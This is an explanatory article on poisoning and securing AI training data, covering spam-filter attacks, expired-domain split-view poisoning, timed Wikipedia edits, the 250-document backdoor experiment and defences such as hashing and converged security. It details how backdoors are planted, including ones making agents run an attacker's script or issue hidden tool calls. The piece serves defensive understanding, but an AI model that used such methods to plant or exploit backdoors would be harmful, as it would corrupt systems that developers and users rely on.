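# Data poisoning and unsecured training data in AI systems, and how converged physical and cyber security addresses them

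## How training data reaches a model and where it can be attacked

Engineers build an AI model by gathering training data, which may be text, images, code or records, and running a program that adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) until the output fits the data. Chatbots, spam filters and medical image classifiers are all built this way, rather than from handwritten rules. Anyone who can alter the training data can therefore alter the model without changing its code. Security researchers use the term data poisoning for deliberately adding or changing training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Anyone who can copy the data also gets whatever it contains, which may be patient files, private messages or trade secrets. Protecting the data involves network security as well as locks, guards and hiring, and some organisations manage these together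 under the name converged security.

Data poisoning predates chatbots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. In 2017 researchers planted the first backdoor by adding a small patch to some training images, which made a classifier mislabel any later picture with the same patch. Training datasets have since grown too large for people to inspect. NIST cites an estimate that a language model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text.

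### The data pipeline

The data pipeline is the series of steps that collect, clean, label, store and deliver data for training. At each step, different people can read and write the data.

| Stage | Who can usually read the data | Who can usually write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection from the web | Anyone | Site owners, people who post on their sites, operators of the collecting software |
| Collection from contractors | The contractor's staff, then the client | The contractor's staff |
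| Cleaning and labelling | Data engineers and labellers | The same people, since every label and deletion is a change |
| Storage | Anyone with access to the account, the server or the drive | Data engineers, administrators, intruders using their passwords |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Training engineers, operators of the machines | Engineers who choose the data; users, if their feedback goes into later training |
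| Backup and disposal | Backup administrators, whoever ends up with the old drive | Anyone who can alter a copy that staff later restore |

Web text passes under three separate authorities on its way in. Site owners decide whether strangers can post. The operator of the crawler, a program that fetches pages in bulk, decides which pages to save and how to turn them into plain text. The model's developer decides which documents to keep. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of a stranger's text would get past all three. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of such pages they swapped real comments for planted ones, leaving the live web alone, and ran the copies through tools that developers actually use.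 Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters for length, repetition, language and quality passed 5.5% of what remained. The product is the share of all crawled pages that would arrive in the final dataset with the attacker's text on board:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

That share is significant, given that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published training dataset. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to land 250 poisoned documents, a number that sufficed in an earlier experiment. Automated commenting can handle that volume. The 0.13% is probably an overestimate, because it treats every page with a comment system as open to the attacker, and many sites require a login or moderate comments. Advertisements, the other route the team examined, failed completely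 because their content never appears in the crawler's plain-text output.

Organisations that need more specific data than web text often buy it. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, point out that collecting and labelling enough data is too expensive for most organisations, which then depend on public or commercial datasets. A data contractor's files are less exposed than the open web because the public can't access them. But the contractor's employees can change the files, and the client may never learn who those employees are. An insider, meaning someone who misuses access that an organisation gave them, can therefore work for a company that the model's developer has never visited.

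Data cleaning can hide tampering that it should catch. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, notes that removing duplicates and standardising formats can strip away the small irregularities that would have exposed a planted record. Labelling gives attackers another opening, because the model also learns from the labels ("spam", "tumour", "helpful answer"). An attacker may not need to change the labels, however. In malware detection, for example, outsiders can submit files to a shared threat database and let antivirus software label them. The files can corrupt a model trained on them even though their labels are correct, a variant that NIST lists as clean-label poisoning.

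AI projects store sensitive data in a different place from ordinary software projects. Programmers normally test with made-up records while the real ones stay in the live system. A model has to train on the real records, so the sensitive data sits in the engineers' workspace, as OWASP's *Development-time threats* explains. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, recommends splitting that workspace into areas with separate permissions. For example, some application engineers need to read training data but not change it. This follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs.

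Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, usually uses text collected from the web. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller, chosen dataset. An outsider can plausibly add text to the pretraining data, but it is diluted by trillions of other words. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, though Hershkovitz considers it easier to steer for an attacker who does reach it, because the datasets are small and narrow. Some systems also keep training after release on what their users type or rate. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, calls for validation each time new data or feedback enters the model.

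A backup is a second full copy of the data, as readable as the original, and a tampered backup poisons the next training run that uses it. Old drives also hold data, so NSA advises erasing any drive before reuse or retirement by overwriting it, erasing its memory blocks or destroying the encryption key needed to read its contents. Backup and disposal get little attention in poisoning research, perhaps because neither involves machine learning.

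### Reading is theft, writing is tampering

Read access and write access call for different defences. Copying a dataset doesn't change it, so integrity checks won't detect the theft, and the defender has to rely on encryption, narrow permissions and logs of unusual downloads. An attacker who tampers with the data may not copy any of it, and the harm can surface months later in a model that another team trained.

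The standard tool against tampering is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes at all. An engineer records the hash when the data arrives and compares it again before training. A digital signature also proves mathematically that a named party approved that exact file, and NSA recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision. The agency also wants a record of provenance (where data came from and who has changed it) that staff can add to but cannot delete from unnoticed. These measures protect data only after the first hash is recorded, so a file that was already poisoned by then will still pass the check.

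NIST observes that attackers who know the training data can design stronger attacks, even if they cannot change it. The commenter in Graf and colleagues' hypothetical example, by contrast, writes without seeing the final dataset. Attackers can also sometimes recover training data from the model itself. Smith and Ingram describe attacks, the earliest from 2015, that reconstruct recognisable faces from a facial-recognition model, so locking up the training images protects them only in part if outsiders can still query the model.

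### The forms of poisoning, with a worked example

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) found that researchers also use "poisoning" for cases in which the attacker runs the training and hands over a finished, corrupted model. The review calls this model poisoning. It requires a different kind of access, and controls on training data do little against it.

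A spam filter shows the arithmetic. SpamBayes, a filter popular in the 2000s, gives every word a score between 0 and 1 by comparing how often it turns up in spam with how often it turns up in legitimate mail. Let S be the number of spam messages in the training data and H the number of legitimate ones, and let s and h be the numbers of each that contain the word. Then:

score = (H × s) / (H × s + S × h)

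A word with a score above 0.5 counts as evidence of spam. Suppose an office trains its filter on 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and the word "invoice" appears in one spam message and ten legitimate ones.

| Training data | S | H | s | h | Score for "invoice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| A labeller marks five legitimate "invoice" messages as spam | 1,005 | 995 | 6 | 5 | 0.54 |
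| An outsider sends ten spam messages containing "invoice" | 1,010 | 1,000 | 11 | 10 | 0.52 |

Five wrong labels among 2,000 turn the word from a sign of honest mail into a sign of spam. The outsider, who cannot change labels, needs ten messages, all of them spam and correctly labeled. The insider needs fewer here because each changed label both adds a message to the spam count and removes one from the honest mail count.

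SpamBayes smooths these scores and combines many of them, so a single word rarely decides how a message is classified. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the whole filter with messages that each contained tens of thousands of dictionary words, which raised the spam score of almost anything a colleague might write. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter blocked or queried so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter. The researchers acknowledge that the 1% figure understates the attack's size. At 2% of the mail, the attack messages contained more than six times as many words as all the genuine messages together, so a defender who counted words instead of messages would have noticed the attack.

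This is an availability attack, which degrades a model generally, whereas targeted poisoning aims to change only chosen outputs. Nelson and colleagues also tested a targeted attack, in which a contractor wants a spam filter to block a rival's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the rival's products and employees. A well-informed attacker kept the chosen message out of the inbox 90% of the time. Guessing only 30% of a target message's words was enough to change the filter's classification for 60% of the targets.

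A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a word, phrase or pattern, is present. In 2017 image experiments, a yellow square on a stop sign made the model classify the sign as a speed-limit sign, but it still correctly classified stop signs without the square. Fendley and colleagues trace how triggers for language models developed from odd strings such as "cf", which a reader might spot, to changes in sentence structure, which a reader would almost certainly miss.

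### Why a poisoned model passes ordinary tests

Developers usually judge a new model on questions it did not train on. This tends to reveal an availability attack, because accuracy falls. Nelson and colleagues built a defence on the same idea. It tests the effect of each training message and discards any that makes the filter noticeably worse. A well-made backdoor passes both checks, because test questions that lack the trigger do not set off the planted behaviour, however many there are.

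In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models from scratch, some on clean text and some on text of which 0.1% was poison. At four billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so these scores did not reveal the poisoning. The backdoor also survived the later training stages, all of which used clean data. Attackers want poisoning to go unnoticed, and researchers who develop poisoning attacks routinely report a poisoned model's performance on clean inputs as one measure of success.

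Defenders have better tools than ordinary benchmarks. Some methods search the training data for clusters of odd examples, and others try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. NIST's review of many such methods is not encouraging. Most target image classifiers with a fixed visual trigger, and screening the data works best when the attacker has poisoned a lot of it. NIST also cites a result showing that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. A model learns to associate yellow squares with speed limits in the same way it learns to associate red octagons with stopping. The two associations differ only in where the training examples came from, and the model's parameters don't record that.

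### False documents at the moment of answering

Many chatbots look up information in a company's files or on the web while they answer. This is called retrieval, and it does not change the model. A false document in the lookup collection can lead a clean model to give a false answer, but the model can no longer use the document once someone deletes it. Deleting a poisoned web page after a model has trained on it does not undo its effect, which is already in the model's parameters. Graf and colleagues warn that removing poison introduced during pretraining may require retraining from scratch.

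NIST separates control of training data from control of the resources a model takes in at run time. Hershkovitz uses the term "data poisoning" more broadly, to include manipulated knowledge stores. The broader usage has some merit, since the same false web page can appear in a chatbot's search results today and in a training set next year. The protective measures also overlap. OWASP applies the same controls to a retrieval collection as to training data because both influence what the model does. But the narrower usage is better for diagnosing a particular failure, because a chatbot's false answer doesn't show where the falsehood came from. If the chatbot still repeats it with retrieval switched off, the training data is the suspected source.

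### Converged security

The people in the pipeline table mostly answer to different security departments. Human resources runs a labeller's background check, the cybersecurity team handles a stolen password, and guards deal with a drive carried out of the building in someone's bag. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines convergence as "formal collaboration between previously disjointed security functions", a definition that WaterISAC's *Cybersecurity and Physical Security Convergence Guide (CISA)* (2021) passes on to American water utilities. Two departments can meet CISA's definition by planning together or by merging under one chief.

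A converged security programme can use three kinds of controls. HSToday, a homeland-security news site, reports on a convergence guide that covers all three together. Physical controls govern who can reach the machines and drives, through locks, guards, cameras and an inventory of hardware. Cyber controls govern what accounts and programs can do, through permissions, encryption, hashes, signatures and logs. Personnel controls govern whom an organisation trusts with access, through vetting staff before they start and withdrawing their access when they leave.

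If a technician removes a drive of training data from a server room at night, the door system logs a valid badge and the storage system logs a failed drive. Neither record is alarming on its own, since drives fail every week. Someone has to compare the two to detect the theft.

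## Poisoning datasets collected from the web: expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

The commenter in Graf and colleagues' estimate has to try hundreds of thousands of pages because outsiders can't know which pages will end up in a dataset. Some dataset makers remove that uncertainty by publishing the full list of web addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, were the first to show how an attacker could exploit this. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker could change the training data and studied the damage that would follow. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an unskilled outsider with little money could get anything into the data at all, and found two ways to do it.

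### Split-view poisoning

Many large image datasets contain the web addresses of images instead of the images themselves. LAION, a non-profit that publishes some of the largest, explains in *Questions, answered* that its datasets pair each address with the text that described the image on the web. LAION downloaded the images once to check how well they matched the text, then discarded them, so anyone who wants to train on a dataset has to download them again. Publishers distribute addresses because the images can take up hundreds of terabytes, and because handing out copies raises copyright and privacy problems.

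The published list stays the same, but the pictures at those addresses can change. People rent domain names (the "example.com" part of an address), and when an owner stops paying, anyone else can register the name. The new owner then decides what every later downloader receives from it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because later downloaders see a different picture from the one the maintainer saw when building the list. The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the list, but can read them and buy the domains hosting pictures whose captions suit the attack.

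To measure the exposure, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains a registrar offered for sale, left out those held by resellers, and worked out how many images an attacker could control for $1,000 by first buying the domains with the most images per dollar. The last column below is each dataset's size multiplied by the share for sale.

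| Dataset | Released | Image links | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 232,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 million | 0.55% | at least 0.02% | 453,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 million | 0.37% | at least 0.02% | 254,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 747,000 |
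| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,000 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 610 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 million | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 190 |

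The paper's text gives the share of each dataset that could be bought as 0.02% to 0.79%, which differs slightly from its table. By either set of figures, every dataset reaches the 0.01% that earlier poisoning attacks often needed. Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images could already be bought within the $1,000 budget, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it.

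The paper's best-known figure is that $60 would have bought 0.01% of LAION-400M. For that dataset:

408,000,000 × 0.0001 = 40,800 images

$60 / 40,800 ≈ $0.0015 per image

That is about a seventh of a cent per image, and the domain registration fees are due again every year. The price per image rises once the domains with the most images per dollar have been bought. Based on the table, the next $940 would buy control of roughly 163,000 more images at a little over half a cent each.

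Carlini and colleagues also tested whether replacing images but keeping their captions would affect a model. They picked ten labels, such as "apple", and for each found 1,000 images that had the word in their captions and were hosted on domains available to buy. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced each label's 1,000 images with a single unrelated picture, then trained a model that matches images to text. The model gave the unrelated picture the planted label for six of the ten labels. In a second test, they tried to make an image generator's safety filter flag ten harmless pictures as sexual content, and succeeded with nine. Each target required changing only 0.00025% of the dataset's images, and the domains for all ten labels together would have cost at most $1,000. The sample is small, though, and all twenty targets shared a single training run. A developer who removes duplicate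 images might also have caught the 1,000 copies, although an attacker could vary them.

Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests for a year. They counted a visitor as a dataset download only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains and made few other requests. By this measure, they found more than 800 downloads in six months. CC3M, by then over four years old, was still downloaded at least 29 times a month.

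None of those downloaders received a poisoned image. The researchers' server returned a "not found" error for every image request, which downloading tools skip. Each domain's home page described the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner.

The team also looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack, by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In CC3M they found one, whose new owner was serving advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but this is weaker evidence that no attack had taken place. About 175 million of its images had changed within months of release, which would have made an attacker's changes hard to spot, and the team could inspect only a sample of a few thousand domains.

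### Frontrunning

Wikipedia forbids bulk crawling of its pages and publishes periodic snapshots instead, so developers usually train on those rather than the live site. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, often within five minutes, but a false statement stays in a snapshot permanently if it is on the page when the snapshot program copies it. Carlini and colleagues call an attack timed to exploit this "frontrunning."

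The English Wikipedia snapshots were predictable. In 2022 they started on the 1st and 20th of each month, took nearly a day, and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. The team could use public records alone to place an edit, conservatively, within an hour on average of when the article was copied. About 32% of the reversions they studied took longer than an hour. After also allowing for edits that would arrive too late, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

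Nobody could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia in a day without running into rate limits and bans, as the researchers acknowledge. They based the estimate on past edit logs and made no edits themselves. The figure is more useful as an attacker's odds of success with a single article, which are about one in fifteen for one attempt and improve with repeated attempts. The odds were higher in 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict, and models for those languages tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

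English language models now depend less on Wikipedia. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, but only 0.067% of the documents in the Dolma 3 dataset. Even if an attacker poisoned 6.5% of those Wikipedia articles, the poisoned articles would make up only about 0.004% of the dataset. That could still matter, since a later experiment planted a backdoor with only 250 documents.

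Graf and colleagues object that the 2023 study did not follow poisoned text through the cleaning and filtering after collection. Their tests suggest that a plausible false claim survives better than gibberish. When they used a language model to rewrite web text, as some developers do before training, the rewriting removed nonsense strings but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. They also trained models on text that favoured one company over its rival, and the models came to favour that company. Fine-tuning on clean data then weakened the bias, more so in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

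### The defences and what they cost

Dataset maintainers can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image alongside its link, so that downloaders can discard any image that has changed.

Websites often resize, crop and recompress images, which changes their hashes, so a hash check also rejects harmless images. Carlini and colleagues measured this using the original files for CC3M. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who requires a match therefore loses 1.8 million available images, nearly all of them presumably harmless, to exclude what may be a handful of poisoned ones. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to an image, would save most of the rejected images, but it offers little protection because attackers can craft a poisoned image with the same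 perceptual hash as the original.

For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order. An attacker would then have to keep a false edit in place for the whole snapshot instead of a few well-chosen minutes. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so if the copying ran over 24 hours, the protected share would be:

1 − 2.5 / 24 ≈ 0.90, or 90%

This assumes that the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts. The alternative is to delay releasing each snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much in the snapshot. However, the snapshot would be slightly older, and someone would have to decide whose corrections to trust. Neither measure helps against falsehoods that editors don't notice, and both are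 less effective for articles with little activity.

Neither defence works well on the open web. Common Crawl's October 2026 snapshot contains 2.16 billion pages, and nobody has trusted originals to compare them with or a team of editors to review them. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many separate sites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them, but they leave the details to others.

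Reviewers for a 2024 security conference objected that the split-view attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that this is true of every large dataset of the past decade, which is nearly right. FaceScrub and PubFig did come with hashes, but most of the popular download scripts for them never checked any. The reviewers are right that the defense was already known, but the attack remains practical as long as people download datasets without using that defense.

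### What maintainers did, and what has changed since

The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets (CC3M, Conceptual 12M and the four from LAION) now come with image hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool which made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. Checking is still optional, though, as the tool's GitHub documentation says it computes hashes by default but lists verifying them as a separate option. LAION also made its hashes optional. According to Carlini and colleagues, it did so because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three more datasets were released without hashes after the paper first appeared.

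Publishing datasets as lists of links remains common. LAION (2024) reissued its largest dataset after removing links to suspected child abuse images, and the new version is still a list of links, though it now includes a hash of each image file, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. Crawls also remain large. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes one that had processed 372 million of 941 million links from DataComp, a public collection of image addresses. The 2023 attack relied on a mismatch between image and caption, so projects like this, which replace the original captions, might weaken it if the new captions describe the image actually downloaded.

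*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) found that DataComp images that no longer download were on average slightly larger, and matched their captions slightly better, than those that still do. Dead links therefore don't affect only low-quality images. However, a dead link doesn't always mean the domain is for sale, since the owner may have just deleted the picture, so this finding does not update the 2023 estimates of what an attacker could buy.

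Some downloaders now handle dead links well but don't check whether the content at working links has changed. *Theia* (2026) describes a program built to collect 100,000 intact pictures from Incidents1M, a dataset shared as links. The program replaced each failed download with another link and rejected partial files and error pages. A complete picture supplied by a domain's new owner would pass those checks.

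Buying lapsed domains is an established business. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* cites the security firm Infoblox, which counted about 65,000 such purchases a day between January and June 2026, almost a fifth of new domain registrations. One group has spent an estimated $7 million on more than 10,000 lapsed domains, or around $700 each, to inherit their visitors and reputation. Someone poisoning a dataset doesn't need visitors, so they can buy much cheaper domains.

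The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the frontrunning weakness before the 2023 paper came out. It has since changed its snapshots, though apparently for other reasons. *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page from its engineering tracker, records the decision to reduce the schedule to once a month and introduce a new, more stable export. Attackers now have fewer snapshots to target, but each one stays current for longer. The new export draws on a running record of edits. Under the design in the foundation's *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions*, the system compares that record with Wikipedia's databases every day and every month. This check finds edits that the system lost or miscopied, but it would not flag a vandal's edit that the system copied correctly. The older export of current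 articles also continues, so the weakness that Carlini and colleagues measured may well persist there.

Wikimedia publishes hashes with its snapshots, but it computes them after copying the content, which is too late to catch a false edit. The hash lists can also break. In September 2025 a user told the Wikimedia Foundation (2025) that one list for English Wikipedia had shrunk from 124 kilobytes to 476 bytes.

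### Why physical security doesn't help here

One attacker buys an expired domain and the other edits Wikipedia, so neither goes near the developer's premises. The developer's engineers later download the poisoned file using their valid accounts. Guards, staff vetting and comparing badge records with network logs would not stop this, because the only people involved on site are authorised staff doing their jobs. Switching on the hash check would help, though whoever runs the download would have to accept a smaller dataset.

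## How few poisoned documents are enough: the 250-document experiment

Attackers can use expired domains and well-timed Wikipedia edits to get text into a dataset, and for at least some backdoors they don't need proportionally more of it when the dataset is bigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich. Researchers had previously described the attacker as controlling a percentage of the training data, because they assumed that the billions of other words a model trains on would dilute the poison.

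### The experiment

The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They normally used 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the normal amount, so the smallest dataset had 6 billion tokens. They trained each of the eight combinations of model and dataset size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, running each setup three times with different random seeds (8 × 3 × 3 = 72).

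The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and write normally without it. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. Anthropic suggests that someone could put such a trigger on a website to make models useless when they read it. The team chose gibberish partly because it can be measured in a freshly pretrained model, whereas many other backdoors, such as one that inserts flaws into code, can be measured only after fine-tuning.

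To measure success, the researchers gave each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and calculated the perplexity of the text it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. If the model assigns probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 50 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, enough for a reader to notice the damage. The last column below gives approximate readings from Anthropic's charts, for models trained on the normal amount of data.

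| Poisoned documents | Outcome | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No reliable backdoor at any size | None |
| 250 | Backdoor at every size | 240 for the smallest model, 400 to 520 for the others |
| 500 | Backdoor at every size | 355 to 460 |

Doubling the number of poisoned documents from 250 to 500 strengthened the backdoor in the smallest model but not noticeably in the three larger ones, which seem to have a threshold instead. The two largest models began responding to the trigger after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which would explain why a total of 100 was not enough.

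The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model but needed no more poison. Extra clean text might dilute the poison, but larger models also learn more from each example, so the two effects could cancel out. The runs with half and double the data help separate these effects because they vary the amount of clean text fourfold for the same model. In those runs, the backdoor still appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents.

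The team also continued training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, to plant a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. When those examples came in blocks of 1,024 with no clean examples between them, planting the backdoor took about four blocks, or roughly 4,000 examples. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one backdoor and one way of mixing in the poison. The more general finding is that the required number hardly grows with the dataset.

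### What this does to the attacker's workload

In 2024 Yiming Zhang and colleagues had shown that an attacker with 0.1% of the pretraining data could plant several kinds of backdoor. For the largest dataset in the 2025 study, that share comes to:

260,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 260,000,000 tokens

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so this would take about 155,000 of them. In the experiment, 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens, were enough. That is about 620 times fewer, and the gap widens as datasets grow.

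| Training data | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 11 trillion tokens | 6.5 million | 0.000004% |

The last row uses NIST's figure for a very large model, and nobody has tested whether 250 documents would be enough at that scale.

At the success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, an attacker would have to try 100,000 to a million pages to land 250 poisoned documents. Landing 155,000 would take attempts on 62 million to 620 million pages, or between 3% and 29% of Common Crawl's October 2026 snapshot.

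Anthropic doubts that the finding helps attackers much. It argues that attackers' main difficulty was always getting a chosen page into the dataset, and that anyone who could guarantee one page could make it longer. But a longer page might not be enough. In the Pythia experiments, packing more poison into each training step made the poison less efficient, and the researchers suspect that a model has to encounter it on many separate steps.

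### Fine-tuning takes even fewer examples

The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The researchers then used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the English-to-German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. The backdoor worked more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

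A formula that the team fitted to the GPT-3.5-turbo results shows what "near-constant" means. With β poisoned examples in a dataset of n:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

For a success rate of 80%, β is then proportional to ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/0.8)]. This equals 3.33 when n is 1,000 and 3.88 when n is 100,000, so 100 times as much data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about 17%. The researchers warn that other formulas would also fit the data. The developer's settings mattered more than dataset size. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model, raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

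Other researchers report similar numbers. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a common theme in earlier work, that tens of poisoned samples are enough. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that it took 50 to fully backdoor an adapter, a small add-on that adjusts an existing model. One labeller could write that many in a few days. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied this route less than the web. Staff vetting and a second reviewer could help.

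### More harmful behaviour seems to need more poison

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result doesn't show that an attacker could plant a complex data-stealing routine, and that the models tested were much smaller than today's largest. Experiments from 2026 support the caution about complexity.

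*SilentCall* (2026) examined a backdoor that makes an AI agent (a model that can use software tools) issue a hidden tool call. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor took hold but did not affect how strong it was afterwards.

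Hu and colleagues planted a more dangerous behaviour during pretraining. Their trigger was meant to make a command-line agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They gave each model 32 attempts per request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the malicious command. After all training, the success rate was 0.0% with 250 documents at every model size they tested, up to 4 billion parameters, and never exceeded 1.4% with 2,500 documents.

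These documents were about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them contain about as much text as the 250 in the gibberish experiment. Even with the amount of text matched, the harmful backdoor was far weaker. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or around 500,000 documents, it succeeded on 92.7% of requests in the 4-billion-parameter model when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, but on only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols.

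Hu and colleagues' results don't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this backdoor. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated runs at higher doses varied widely.

| Experiment | Stage | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples |
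|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 250 enough, 100 too few |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Switching to German | 50 to 90 |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | Hidden tool call | About 1,000, never under 750 |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Running an attacker's script | 2,500 nearly useless, about 500,000 effective with an ordinary trigger |

For some kinds of poisoning, the poisoned share of the data does matter. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) made models favour a chosen person, religion or country without any trigger, and found that 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured general damage to a model's writing instead of a backdoor. Perplexity on clean text rose as a power of the poisoned share, so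 an attacker who wants to spoil a model for everyone has to add poisoned data in proportion to the size of the dataset.

A likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so the model learns nothing from it that contradicts the backdoor. When poisoned documents target everyday behaviour, the training data also contains clean examples of that behaviour, which counteract the poison.

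### Later training removes some backdoors

Developers put a pretrained model through several more stages of training before release. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives these stages. They found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

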